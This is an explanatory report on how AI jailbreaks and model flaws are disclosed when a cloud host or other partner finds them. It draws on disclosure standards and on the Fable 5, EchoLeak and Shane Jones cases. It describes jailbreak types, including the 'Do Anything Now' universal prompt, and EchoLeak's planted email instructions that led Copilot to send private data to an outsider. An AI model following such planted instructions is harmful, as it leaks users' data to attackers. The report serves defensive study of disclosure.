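# When a commercial partner finds a vulnerability in an AI model: who discloses it and who decides what to do

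## What is a model vulnerability, and who is able to fix one?

A model vulnerability is a weakness in an AI model that lets someone get help its developer meant it to refuse, such as working attack software or instructions for a weapon. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Many businesses rent the model from a cloud host, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that offers other firms' models to its own customers. Cloud hosts, corporate customers, investors and hired testers are all the developer's partners, and sometimes a partner finds a vulnerability before the developer does. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, and a US government order then led Anthropic to take the model offline for 19 days.

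Who should be told about a vulnerability depends largely on who can fix it. For ordinary software, that is usually the company that wrote it. A rented AI model involves more companies, and each sees and controls a different part of the process.

### One request, from the employee to the model and back

Suppose an analyst at a bank pastes some code into the bank's internal assistant and asks whether the code has security holes. The bank is an enterprise customer, meaning an organisation that uses a model in its work or builds products on it. Its engineers built the assistant on Claude, which they access through Bedrock. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out models from many developers through Bedrock.

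The request first passes through the bank's own software, where the bank can see more than anyone else involved. It knows which employee is asking, can log the full question and answer, and can attach instructions or internal documents before sending the text on. It can also filter the text, for example with Bedrock Guardrails, a set of adjustable filters sold by AWS that screen for hateful or violent material, personal data and attempted attacks on the model. The bank cannot alter the model itself.

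On Bedrock, the request then goes to AWS rather than to the developer. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a page of the Bedrock manual, the developer delivers its model to AWS, and AWS copies the software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore has no access to the logs, the prompts or the answers. AWS screens the traffic for abuse, and until Fable 5 it did so entirely with software. The April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* ruled out any human reading of prompts and reserved only AWS's right to give developers anonymised statistics. Under the stricter terms for Fable 5 in the November version, AWS keeps all of the model's traffic for up to 30 days, its employees may read what the automated checks flag, and it can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or ignores its questions.

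Inside those accounts, the text reaches the model and the safeguards Anthropic built for it. These safeguards, which come with the model, include training to decline dangerous requests and separate filters on inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the policy for its most capable models, applies the same usage rules and real-time filters on every cloud. A host may also add its own filters. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes one, for images of child sexual abuse, as separate from the filters that ship with Anthropic's models.

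The answer returns by the same route, and an analyst who gets a refusal may not know whose safeguard produced it. AWS's customer guide *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* lists the model's training, the developer's usage policy and AWS's own abuse detection as possible sources of a refusal.

How much customer data the developer sees varies by cloud, and at Amazon it changed twice in 2026. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, Anthropic required Bedrock customers to let AWS send it their prompts and answers, which Anthropic would store for 30 days and people might review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports complaints that many companies had chosen Bedrock precisely because such data never left AWS. One German practitioner called the requirement a deal breaker. The requirement was gone by November.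 According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want Fable 5 must now accept review by AWS, and AWS passes none of their content to the developer.

Other clouds divide the work differently. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that in Foundry, Microsoft's model service, Anthropic runs Claude itself, even when the machines are Microsoft's, and reviews flagged content. For OpenAI's models in the same service, Microsoft does the hosting, filtering and reviewing, and OpenAI cannot see the prompts. Google Cloud keeps logs of every Fable 5 prompt and answer for up to 30 days and requires customers to enable sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* places the retained data in Google's cloud. Both statements can be true only if Anthropic's tools analyse the logs inside Google's cloud.

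These details determine who can notice an attack. Anthropic argues that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. On Bedrock, AWS now holds the records that would show such a pattern, so Anthropic may learn of it only if AWS tells them. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a September 2026 plan from Anthropic, describes an arrangement in which the customer stores the monitoring data, Anthropic's automated systems search it, and the warnings go to the customer's own staff. A bank's security team could then learn of a working attack before anyone at Anthropic does.

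The developer is nearly the only party that can change a model's safeguards. Only Anthropic can retrain Claude or the filters that ship with it. Anthropic can also loosen the safeguards for chosen customers. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, approved security professionals have fewer requests blocked, both on Anthropic's own platform and on several clouds. The same prompt can therefore be a breach of the safeguards on one account and permitted work on another, so a vulnerability report is hard to interpret unless the finder states what level of access it had. The host's strongest power is to switch the model off entirely for its own customers. InfoQ reported that when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, it had to ask AWS to cut off access on Bedrock.

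### Jailbreaks, classifiers and the safety margin

A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards is usually called a jailbreak, or bypass. Early jailbreaks only had to get around the model's training. Developers have since added safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they score as dangerous. An attacker therefore now has to fool several systems at once.

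The analyst's question shows why it is hard to define what a classifier should block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. Fixing a known bug is benign. Searching code for flaws that other available models could also find is "low-risk dual use", meaning that it can help attackers but mostly helps defenders. Anthropic wants to allow much of this work but still blocks a large fraction of it. Searching for flaws that other widely available models cannot find is high-risk, as is writing code that exploits a flaw, and Fable 5's classifiers should block both. The last group, prohibited use, includes ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. The analyst's request could fall into the second or third group, depending on the code, and the boundary between them shifts whenever a rival releases a better model.

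Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more of the harmful ones. These probably harmless requests make up the safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the June events, reports that Fable 5's margin is much larger than that of any earlier launch. Anthropic expected the extra refusals to frustrate users and accepted this in order to release the model widely.

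The margin also underlies the distinction that Anthropic draws between jailbreaks:

- A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request lies inside the safety margin, or at worst in ambiguous territory just beyond it. The answer is very unlikely to do harm.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks some specific dangerous behaviour and nothing more. Anthropic typically rates these as low to moderate in severity, because the narrowness limits what an attacker can do.
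- A universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviour with one technique.

Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an example of a universal jailbreak in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). "Do Anything Now", a passage of text that circulated after ChatGPT's launch, worked when users added it to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, chemical weapons or sexual content. Hayum uses "universal" a little more broadly than Anthropic does. His universal jailbreak may work across unrelated subjects, while Anthropic's needs only to open up one class of harm, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a given technique is universal.

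A wide margin forbids more, so there are more restrictions to bypass. A finder can truthfully report bypassing a model's safeguards without having obtained anything an attacker would want. Much of the dispute over Fable 5 was about whether the Amazon researchers' bypass was of this kind.

### Why a jailbreak is not an ordinary software bug

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary bug by correcting the faulty lines and testing that the fault has gone, but a model's vulnerability isn't in lines of code that can be corrected. The model learns from examples which requests to refuse and which to answer, and the boundary it learns is approximate. CNAS explains that better examples make the boundary more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly from its training, so some requests will always fall on the wrong side.

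Repairs are statistical for the same reason. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the method that Amazon had reported, and said it blocked the method in over 99% of cases. Most engineers would consider a software patch broken if it failed once in every few hundred attempts, but that is a good result for a classifier, particularly one backed by other safeguards. Anthropic adds that the few answers that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

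The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Patches to ordinary software sometimes break things by accident, but a classifier protects by refusing borderline requests, and legitimate users make many of those. AWS mentions police analysts who review threats, health workers who process notes from crisis calls, and moderators who read abusive posts. A developer that closes a jailbreak quickly by refusing a broad range of requests may hinder these people more than it hinders attackers.

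A single finding can concern several firms. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long passed reports of software flaws between finders and companies, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a notice about two techniques that worked on a number of AI services. When many ordinary software products share a faulty component, one corrected component serves them all. AI developers share no such component, so each has to retrain its own model or classifier, and a finder who tells only one of them may leave the others exposed. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how to report AI flaws, gives this as a main reason for better coordination between firms.

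No known method makes a model immune to attack. Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible", and results from 2026 support that view, though they also show that defences can make attacks much harder. According to CNAS, testers in January spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. The next month the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, developed a stronger automated method of attack. In April its researchers needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Anthropic, nobody had found one for Fable 5 as of June 30. The discovery of a jailbreak is therefore little evidence by itself of whether a developer was careless; how broadly the jailbreak works and how much effort it took to find are better evidence.

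### When the flaw lies in the product

Some failures of AI products are caused mainly by something outside the model. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a company's mail and documents to answer employees' questions. An outsider could send an employee a message containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, it could read the message, follow the instructions and send private data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

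In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recognises a familiar and dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a route by which data can leave. All three are product design choices. Microsoft decided what Copilot could read and which web addresses its answers could reach. The defences that failed were also Microsoft's. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the case, lists among them a filter for planted instructions, a step that removes suspicious links and a rule that limits connections to approved addresses.

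Microsoft could therefore repair the flaw by itself. Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. On June 11 Microsoft published an advisory that rated the flaw critical and said customers did not need to take any action, SecurityWeek reported. The flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists Microsoft as both the vendor and the body that assigned the number, Copilot as the affected product, and known exploitation as "none" (GCVE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

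Some vulnerabilities involve both the product and the model. EchoLeak worked partly because a language model may follow instructions in text it should only have read, and closing one route for data to leave Copilot does not fix that. Willison had already seen related attacks on a dozen other products. Someone who finds such a vulnerability may have one problem to report to the product's maker and another to report to the model's developer.

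The host's service, with its accounts, logs and network, sits between the model and the application. According to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS is responsible for handling incidents in Bedrock itself, and customers are responsible for the security of what they set up on it. A different firm repairs flaws in the model, the service and the application, though the others can often limit the damage in the meantime.

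| Where the flaw lies | Example | Who can repair it | What others can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | A jailbreak that defeats the model's training and classifiers | The developer | The host can cut off access; the customer can add filters or change models |
| Host's service | A fault that exposes one customer's logs to another | The cloud host | The customer can stop sending sensitive data |
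| Customer's application | An assistant that leaks private files, as in EchoLeak | The firm that built the application, whether a customer or a software vendor such as Microsoft | The developer can train the model to resist planted instructions; the host can suspend the application's access |

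## What do the established rules of disclosure say when the finder is another company?

The standard procedure for reporting software security flaws is called coordinated disclosure. The finder, the person or organisation that discovers a flaw, reports it privately to those who can fix it, and they agree on when to tell others. The same rules apply when the finder is a company. It should go to the product's maker first, help the maker reproduce the problem, and stay silent for an agreed period while the maker works on a fix. Most of these rules are voluntary, though some laws now require parts of them. They give less guidance on flaws that affect several competing firms at once, and they barely address when to tell a government.

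### From report to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated disclosures since 1988, and its *CVD Guide* is one of the main descriptions of the practice. Two international standards cover the role of the vendor, the firm that makes or maintains the product. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers what the vendor does in between. CERT/CC adapts ISO/IEC 30111 into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

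The finder first looks for the vendor's reporting channel, usually a security email address or web page. The report should contain enough documentation and test material for the vendor to check the claim, according to *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) from FIRST, an international association of security response teams. FIRST also asks everyone involved to acknowledge each message they receive. This matters because a vendor's silence is a common reason finders give up and publish on their own.

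Next, the vendor's staff try to reproduce the flaw by following the finder's steps. If they succeed, they rank it against the other open reports. If they fail, or decide that the behaviour is not a vulnerability, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. A coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC, that passes reports between finders and vendors, helps them agree on timing and can offer its own technical analysis when they disagree.

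The vendor then develops and tests a fix. If this takes a long time, FIRST suggests giving users a temporary workaround, even one that makes the product work less well.

While the vendor works on a fix, the parties usually observe an embargo. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* defines this as an informal agreement among peers not to publish information about the flaw until a set time. Any participant can propose a date, and the others can accept or reject it. The embargo covers both descriptions of the flaw and exploits, which are working code that takes advantage of it. Once the embargo expires, anyone may publish. If attackers are already using the flaw, CERT/CC considers the embargo "effectively moot" and expects everyone to be ready to publish whatever advice they have.

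Normally, the vendor publishes an advisory together with the fix, and users install it. Deployment is a separate phase because a patch protects only users who have installed it.

Finders largely accept this procedure. FIRST cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and only 4% published everything at once.

### Suppliers, customers and rivals

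The ISO standards mainly address vendors and assume one finder and one vendor. FIRST wrote its guidelines for cases with more companies. It calls a firm that supplies technology an upstream vendor, and a firm that builds on it a downstream vendor. A model's developer is therefore upstream of a cloud host, and the host is upstream of a bank that builds an assistant on the model. FIRST's definition of a finder includes organisations, so a host that discovers a jailbreak is both a finder and a downstream vendor.

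CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes the closest software equivalent. Someone reports a flaw in a product, and the product's maker traces it to another firm's software library. The maker reports the flaw to the library's developer, who writes the fix. All other makers whose products contain the library then have to update to the new version. By the same logic, a host that finds a jailbreak in a rented model should report it to the model's developer.

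The developer also has duties to the firms that depend on its products. FIRST advises vendors to know who those firms are, set up trusted channels with them before anything goes wrong, and tell them when disclosure will happen. It lists fixing a flaw without informing everyone downstream as a common failure. On timing, FIRST asks vendors only to communicate with other firms "at appropriate times", so a developer could follow this advice whether it warned its hosts a day or a month before publication.

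Companies also find flaws in the products of rivals, which FIRST calls peer vendors. FIRST acknowledges that a vendor may withhold what it knows "for perceived competitive advantage", and it recommends cooperating to protect shared customers or bringing in a coordinator. Even when information about a flaw is public, a vendor may not realise that the flaw affects its own product, or may be slow to act. In 1999 one program for DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, adopted a defence against a weakness in the protocol, and its supporters explained the defence on public mailing lists. Many competing programs still lacked it in 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical attack.

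Some AI companies already act as finders under these rules. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) governs flaws that OpenAI discovers in other firms' software, including software it uses internally. Google researchers privately told OpenAI about the "divergence attack", which made ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data, and waited the customary 90 days before publishing their 2023 paper on it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites this as an example of disclosure working between companies.

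### Telling a government before the public

FIRST's guidelines give no advice on whether or when to tell a government about a flaw before a fix exists. Guidance on disclosure that does mention governments mostly has them helping others. The guide to good practice from GFCE, an international forum on cybersecurity capacity, gives them a facilitating role. National response teams, for instance, can act as coordinators.

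FIRST defines disclosure as giving information to any party not believed to have known it already, so a private briefing to officials is a disclosure even if the public never hears of it. FIRST also asks finders, vendors and coordinators to tell each other their disclosure plans. Together, these general rules suggest that a company planning to brief officials should inform the developer first.

However, CERT/CC's definition of an embargo only restrains the parties from publishing. Unless they have agreed on something stricter, a finder could privately brief a government official on the first day without clearly breaking the embargo.

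A response team that forwards reports and offers technical help acts like any other coordinator, but the software guidelines don't cover coordinators with the power to order a product off the market. FIRST comes closest, with a general warning against escalation, including legal action, on the grounds that real or perceived coercion discourages security research. That warning mainly protects finders from angry vendors.

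### Vultron: three processes in every case

Allen Householder of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a more formal account of these cases in *Designing Vultron* (2022). Vultron is a protocol, a set of rules and message types that would let many organisations manage one disclosure together. CERT/CC's *Vultron Process Models* describes three linked processes, which each participant runs in parallel with the others:

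- Report management covers what an organisation does with the report it has received. Carnegie Mellon University's *Vultron Update* (2023) divides this into intake, validation, prioritisation, action and closure. An organisation can also accept a report as valid and defer work on it.
- Embargo management covers the agreement to stay silent. At first there is no embargo. Someone proposes one, the others accept or reject it, and the participants may later revise it or end it.
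- The case state records six facts about the flaw: whether the vendor knows of it, whether a fix is ready, whether the fix is in place, whether the public knows, whether an exploit is public, and whether attacks have occurred.

A vendor cannot prepare a fix for a flaw it does not know about or deploy a fix that is not ready, so the three facts about the vendor allow only four combinations: unaware, aware, fix ready, and fix deployed. The three facts about the wider world can occur in any of eight combinations, so a case with one vendor has 4 × 8 = 32 possible states, rather than the 64 that six independent facts would give.

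With three vendors, each can be at any of four stages on the path to a fix, while the facts about the wider world, which have eight possible combinations, are the same for all. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 512 possible states, and all three vendors are at the same stage in only 32 of them.

Vendors affected by the same vulnerability share one embargo. CERT/CC's *Message Types* explains that each participant manages reports separately, while embargo management is "global to the case". A firm that fixes the flaw in a week therefore has to stay silent as long as a firm that has not yet opened the report. The fast firm may want to publish so that its customers know they are safe, while the slow firm may need months. Either can end the embargo for both, by accident or on purpose.

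Adding firms also makes leaks more likely. CERT/CC warns that the chance of an embargo failing "grows dramatically" as more parties join, and it suggests shorter embargoes for large cases. But it also suggests that vendors give downstream firms extra time to adopt a fix. Large cases tend to involve many downstream firms, so these suggestions often conflict. Someone has to decide whether the greater danger is a leak or disclosure before downstream firms have adopted the fix, and an informal agreement among peers gives nobody that authority.

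Communication also gets harder as more companies become involved. If every company talks directly to every other, four companies need six channels and ten need 45. CERT/CC concludes that direct contact between all parties does not scale well, which is a practical reason to use a coordinator.

### A jailbreak that affects three developers

An invented example shows where these rules help with AI models. Suppose a cloud host offers models from three developers, A, B and C. The host's security team finds a way of phrasing requests that makes A's model write working attack code, then tries it on the other two models. In 100 attempts on each of the three models, the phrasing works 60 times on A's, 30 times on B's and five times on C's.

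CERT/CC distinguishes between vertical and horizontal cases when many firms are involved. In a vertical case, such as the faulty library, one firm writes the fix for every product. In a horizontal case, each maker has to produce its own fix, as A, B and C must here. CERT/CC describes horizontal cases in software as rare and unusually hard. One from 2002, involving flaws in how many products handled a network protocol called SNMP, remains among the most complex it has coordinated. Jailbreaks often work on several developers' models, so AI firms may face horizontal cases routinely.

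On day 0, the host sends each developer a report through its security channel. Each report gives the prompts, the exact model version, how the team reached the model, what permissions its account had and how many attempts succeeded. The host should tell all three that other developers are affected, because otherwise they cannot agree on a common embargo. Whether it may name those developers depends on its contracts.

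**Day 3.** A and B reproduce the jailbreak. An engineer at C tries it ten times, is refused every time and rejects the report in good faith. But if the jailbreak works 5% of the time, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 attempts, the chance of no success falls below 1%. Ten failed attempts at a jailbreak are therefore weak evidence that it doesn't work, although a software flaw that fails to appear in ten careful attempts may well not be there.

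On day 5, the host proposes a 30-day embargo. A wants 14 days because it expects to finish quickly, and B asks for 60. C does not accept that it has a vulnerability and sees no reason to agree to an embargo.

**Day 14.** A has trained a new classifier and put it into service. The three developers now stand at different points:

| Developer | Report | Fix | Preferred timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Confirmed | In service | Publish now |
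| B | Confirmed | In training | Wait until day 60 |
| C | Rejected | None | No embargo |

If A publishes the details, it gives attackers a technique that still works on B's model and sometimes on C's. FIRST warns that one vendor's fix can reveal the same flaw in another's product. It also suggests a middle course, in which a firm announces that a problem exists and when it will release details, without hinting at how to exploit the problem. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, did this in April 2016 when it gave users five days' notice of a set of serious fixes. A could publish a similar notice, or say nothing and leave its new classifier running.

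The host can send C the full record of its 100 attempts and ask C to run as many. If C still refuses, the host can ask CERT/CC to test the claim and mediate. A coordinator would also help if the models run on other clouds. Two more hosts would bring the total to six companies, which would need 15 channels to communicate directly but only six through a coordinator. However, one more organisation would then know about the vulnerability.

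Throughout the case, the host can filter requests or suspend access to a model. It may also hold the logs that would reveal whether customers are using the jailbreak. If there are real attacks in the logs, most of the reason for secrecy is gone, but the host may be the only participant that knows about the attacks.

The later stages of disclosure can be simpler for AI models than for other software. When a developer changes its classifier, the bank's analysts have nothing to install, so the developer mostly avoids the long wait for users to patch. But if a host runs its own copy of the model, the developer still has to get the new safeguards to that host, and a jailbreak fixed on one cloud could keep working for a while on another.

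### Flaws that are not security bugs

It is harder to decide which failures this procedure should cover. The CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A model that gives dangerous mental health advice, or ranks job applicants unfairly, may harm none of the three. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a wider term, "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that a model's makers defined.

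They also explain why reports about models are hard to judge. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so its maker learns almost nothing from a report of one missed message. A report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable. Other errors are unacceptable even once. For errors between these extremes, the finder needs enough fairly chosen examples to show that the failures exceed what the maker already expects. The maker can also change a hosted model without users noticing, and the finder may then be unable to show that the flaw existed.

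Their remedy starts with the model card, a document in which a developer describes what a model is for and where it falls short. In it, the developer would state claims that others can test. The maker of a malware detector, for example, might promise to flag no more than one harmless file in 1,000 and to miss no more than one malicious file in ten. A finder would then submit sample inputs and outputs, arguing that they contradict the card. The developer would check the samples and decide whether they fall within the card's stated scope. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the developer would never show the finder.

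The panel is the part most useful to companies. When a host and a developer disagree, each has commercial reasons for its view, and the developer often has the only data that could settle the dispute. Cattell and colleagues argue that a vendor should not have sole authority over such disputes. They acknowledge that this departs from the CVE system, in which vendors can often assign identifiers for their own products.

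One weakness of the scheme is that the developer writes the document others use to judge its model. One scope statement the paper lists as acceptable declares that a model has no protections and that planted instructions are therefore out of scope. A developer could promise so little that few reports would succeed. The paper partly addresses this with a "common use" clause, which would bring any sufficiently widespread use of a model into scope even if the developer had not planned for it. Cattell later wrote in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the process was untested. The document announced a trial of part of the process at a public testing event.

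Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors from security, law, machine learning and policy. The paper argues that developers cannot find every flaw themselves and that outsiders who find one face needless obstacles. A company's terms of service may forbid the testing that revealed the flaw, and many firms offer only an email address for reports. Finders often stay silent or tell one developer but not the others, a pattern that the survey behind *FLARE-AI* also found.

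They make four main proposals:

- Finders would use a standard report form, with the system and time, steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and, where relevant, how often the bad output appears.
- Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules of conduct.
- Developers would widen their bounty programmes, which pay for reports, beyond security to safety and trustworthiness.
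- A new Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports and send them to everyone who needs them.

Research on company policies supports the complaint about scope. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), a study of 264 firms, found that some vendors dismiss AI-related reports or have no way to receive them. Vendors and researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most real incidents involved unsafe content. HackerOne, which sells services for handling vulnerability reports, writes in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires organisations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a disclosure policy, though the standard is not itself binding law.

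Longpre and Appel had independent researchers in mind, so a commercial partner fits their scheme awkwardly. They separate contracted testers from third parties with no contractual relationship to the developer, and allow for grey areas between them. A cloud host has a contract with the developer, but the contract may not require it to test anything. The host can afford lawyers and probably knows whom to call at the developer, but it has difficulty knowing whom else to tell. The proposed centre would help by sending reports to affected developers, hosting services, application makers and government agencies, and to the public only after a delay. Governments would then regularly be among the early recipients, which the FIRST guidelines did not provide for. But CERT/CC's warning about embargoes would also apply to the centre, because an unfixed jailbreak is harder to keep secret when more people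 know of it.

### Where Transluce draws the line

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is dated August 2026 and distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Transluce generally reports security vulnerabilities to the developer before publishing, and decides case by case how to handle behavioural flaws.

Transluce counts a reproducible finding as a security vulnerability only if it meets three conditions: people widely agree that the behaviour is undesirable, malicious actors could exploit it for meaningful help in causing concrete, near-term harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Conventional security holes usually meet these conditions. Transluce also includes a "small minority" of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and severe failures involving cyberattacks or biological weapons. It will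 generally publish within 60 days of notifying the developer, unless both sides agree to extend the deadline and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem.

Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation, deception, hate speech and poor handling of users' mental health. Transluce treats them differently because keeping them secret may achieve nothing. Delaying disclosure protects people when attackers could use the information and the developer can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. Nobody knows how to stop a model from flattering users within 60 days, and an attacker gains little from learning that it does. But users who knew could choose a safer product.

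This reasoning is sound, but the condition about a fix is hard to apply to jailbreaks. A classifier trained to block one technique, like the one Anthropic trained after Amazon's report, is a specific fix, but a model's general weakness to jailbreaks has no such fix. The same finding could meet the condition or fail it, depending on whether the finder reports a technique or a general weakness. To qualify, a narrow jailbreak must also produce answers that would give an attacker meaningful help.

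Transluce's policy would allow it to inform all three developers in the example. If Transluce believes a vulnerability may transfer to other models, it may give details to their developers and to the platforms that host them. The policy also lets Transluce withhold details that would mainly help attackers, and skip advance notice to firms that retaliate against researchers. The policy has no provision for telling governments early.

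The policy is meant to satisfy AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find in these evaluations. A cloud host testing a model it also sells is hardly an independent third party, so the standard does not clearly apply to it.

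A contract can override even Transluce's disclosure policy. When a developer grants Transluce special access under a non-disclosure agreement, Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its rules as far as the agreement allows. A commercial partner works under a contract from the start, and that contract may take precedence over any disclosure guideline in determining whom the partner can tell.

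## What did earlier cases involving Microsoft and OpenAI show?

In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, reported what he believed was a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Microsoft's security staff closed his case the same day and suggested that he contact OpenAI. A few months later Microsoft found a jailbreak, which it named Skeleton Key, in models from six developers. This time it told the developers privately, added filters to its cloud and then published the finding. Throughout this period Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI, had an observer on its board, and sold access to its models and products built on them.

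### Shane Jones's report

Jones was a principal software engineering lead, but he found the problem through his own research. According to a January 30, 2024 article in GeekWire, a technology news site, he told his managers on December 1, 2023, and they asked him to also file a report in Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The staff who ran the system replied that day. They monitored Microsoft's network and user accounts for threats, and the problem he reported did not seem to affect either. They suggested that he send feedback through OpenAI's website and ended the reply with "I am proceeding with case closure."

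That answer matched Microsoft's published rules. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) excluded cases in which only the attacker sees the manipulated response. Researchers were to report these through the product's feedback channel, like ordinary bugs. Someone who tricks an image generator into drawing a violent scene is usually the only person who sees the result at first, so most jailbreaks were not the security team's responsibility.

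Jones sent the details through OpenAI's website on December 9 and, by his account, heard nothing. On December 14 he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He wrote that the vulnerability still worked and that people could use it to make "disturbing, violent images", but did not explain the method. He had given OpenAI five days, far less than the 60 or 90 that many finders allow, but an attacker could have learned little from the letter except that someone had found a weakness.

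Soon after Jones told Microsoft about the letter, his manager contacted him. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a later letter to Microsoft's board, Jones writes that the legal department had "demanded that I delete the post, which I reluctantly did". His manager had promised that the lawyers would email an explanation. Jones says it never came, and that he never learned whether Microsoft had passed his letter to OpenAI's board. Microsoft did not explain the deletion in the statements that GeekWire printed.

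In late January 2024, fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media linked them to a group that used several AI tools, including Microsoft Designer, which relied partly on DALL-E 3. On January 30, Jones wrote to Washington State's attorney general and three members of Congress, calling the images an example of the abuse he had warned about. He also asked the government to create a system for reporting AI risks that would protect employees from retaliation. He offered no evidence that the method he had found was used to make the images, and GeekWire reported that the images' origin was unclear.

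### The dispute over whether the method worked

Both companies rejected Jones's claim once it was public. Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated and that his techniques did not get past the safety filters in any of its image tools. It later added that it had encouraged him to use OpenAI's reporting channels because the product was OpenAI's. It also said that a senior Microsoft manager had passed his report on. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received the report and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems.

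Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a bypass. OpenAI said it had removed the most explicit material from the training data, built classifiers to steer the model, and added checks on requests and finished images in its products. Jones claimed to have bypassed "some" of the filters. If his technique defeated one layer but failed at the next, he and the company could both have been honest in disagreeing about whether it was a bypass. But Jones also said that the technique produced violent images, which is hard to reconcile with the denials unless the filters permitted such images anyway. Neither he nor the companies published the method or any test results, so outsiders could not determine whose account was correct.

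It is also unclear from the companies' accounts when OpenAI tested the method. It may have done so in December, decided that the method did not work and never told Jones. He took the silence as a sign that nobody was acting, and said this was why he went public. Even a short rejection with reasons would have let him contest the decision privately.

### From one jailbreak to a whole product

Over the next two months, Jones extended his complaint beyond a single bypass to Copilot Designer, Microsoft's own image tool, which used DALL-E 3. On February 14 he called for the tool's temporary withdrawal in an internal post that received more than 70,000 views. On March 6 he wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He gave the board an archive of more than 200 images that he found concerning.

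Some of these images appeared without a jailbreak. Jones reported that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. OpenAI had disclosed a similar tendency in October 2023, in a document about DALL-E 3's risks. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. When Microsoft declined, he suggested adding warnings and changing the Android app's age rating from "Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He says Microsoft did neither.

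The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter and declined further comment, according to the Associated Press report *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024). Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels". In his letter to the board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones describes one of those channels as an email address that reached five employees. Senders received no tracking number, and he knew of no deadline for a reply. He adds that a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the product's team did not receive reports sent there about it.

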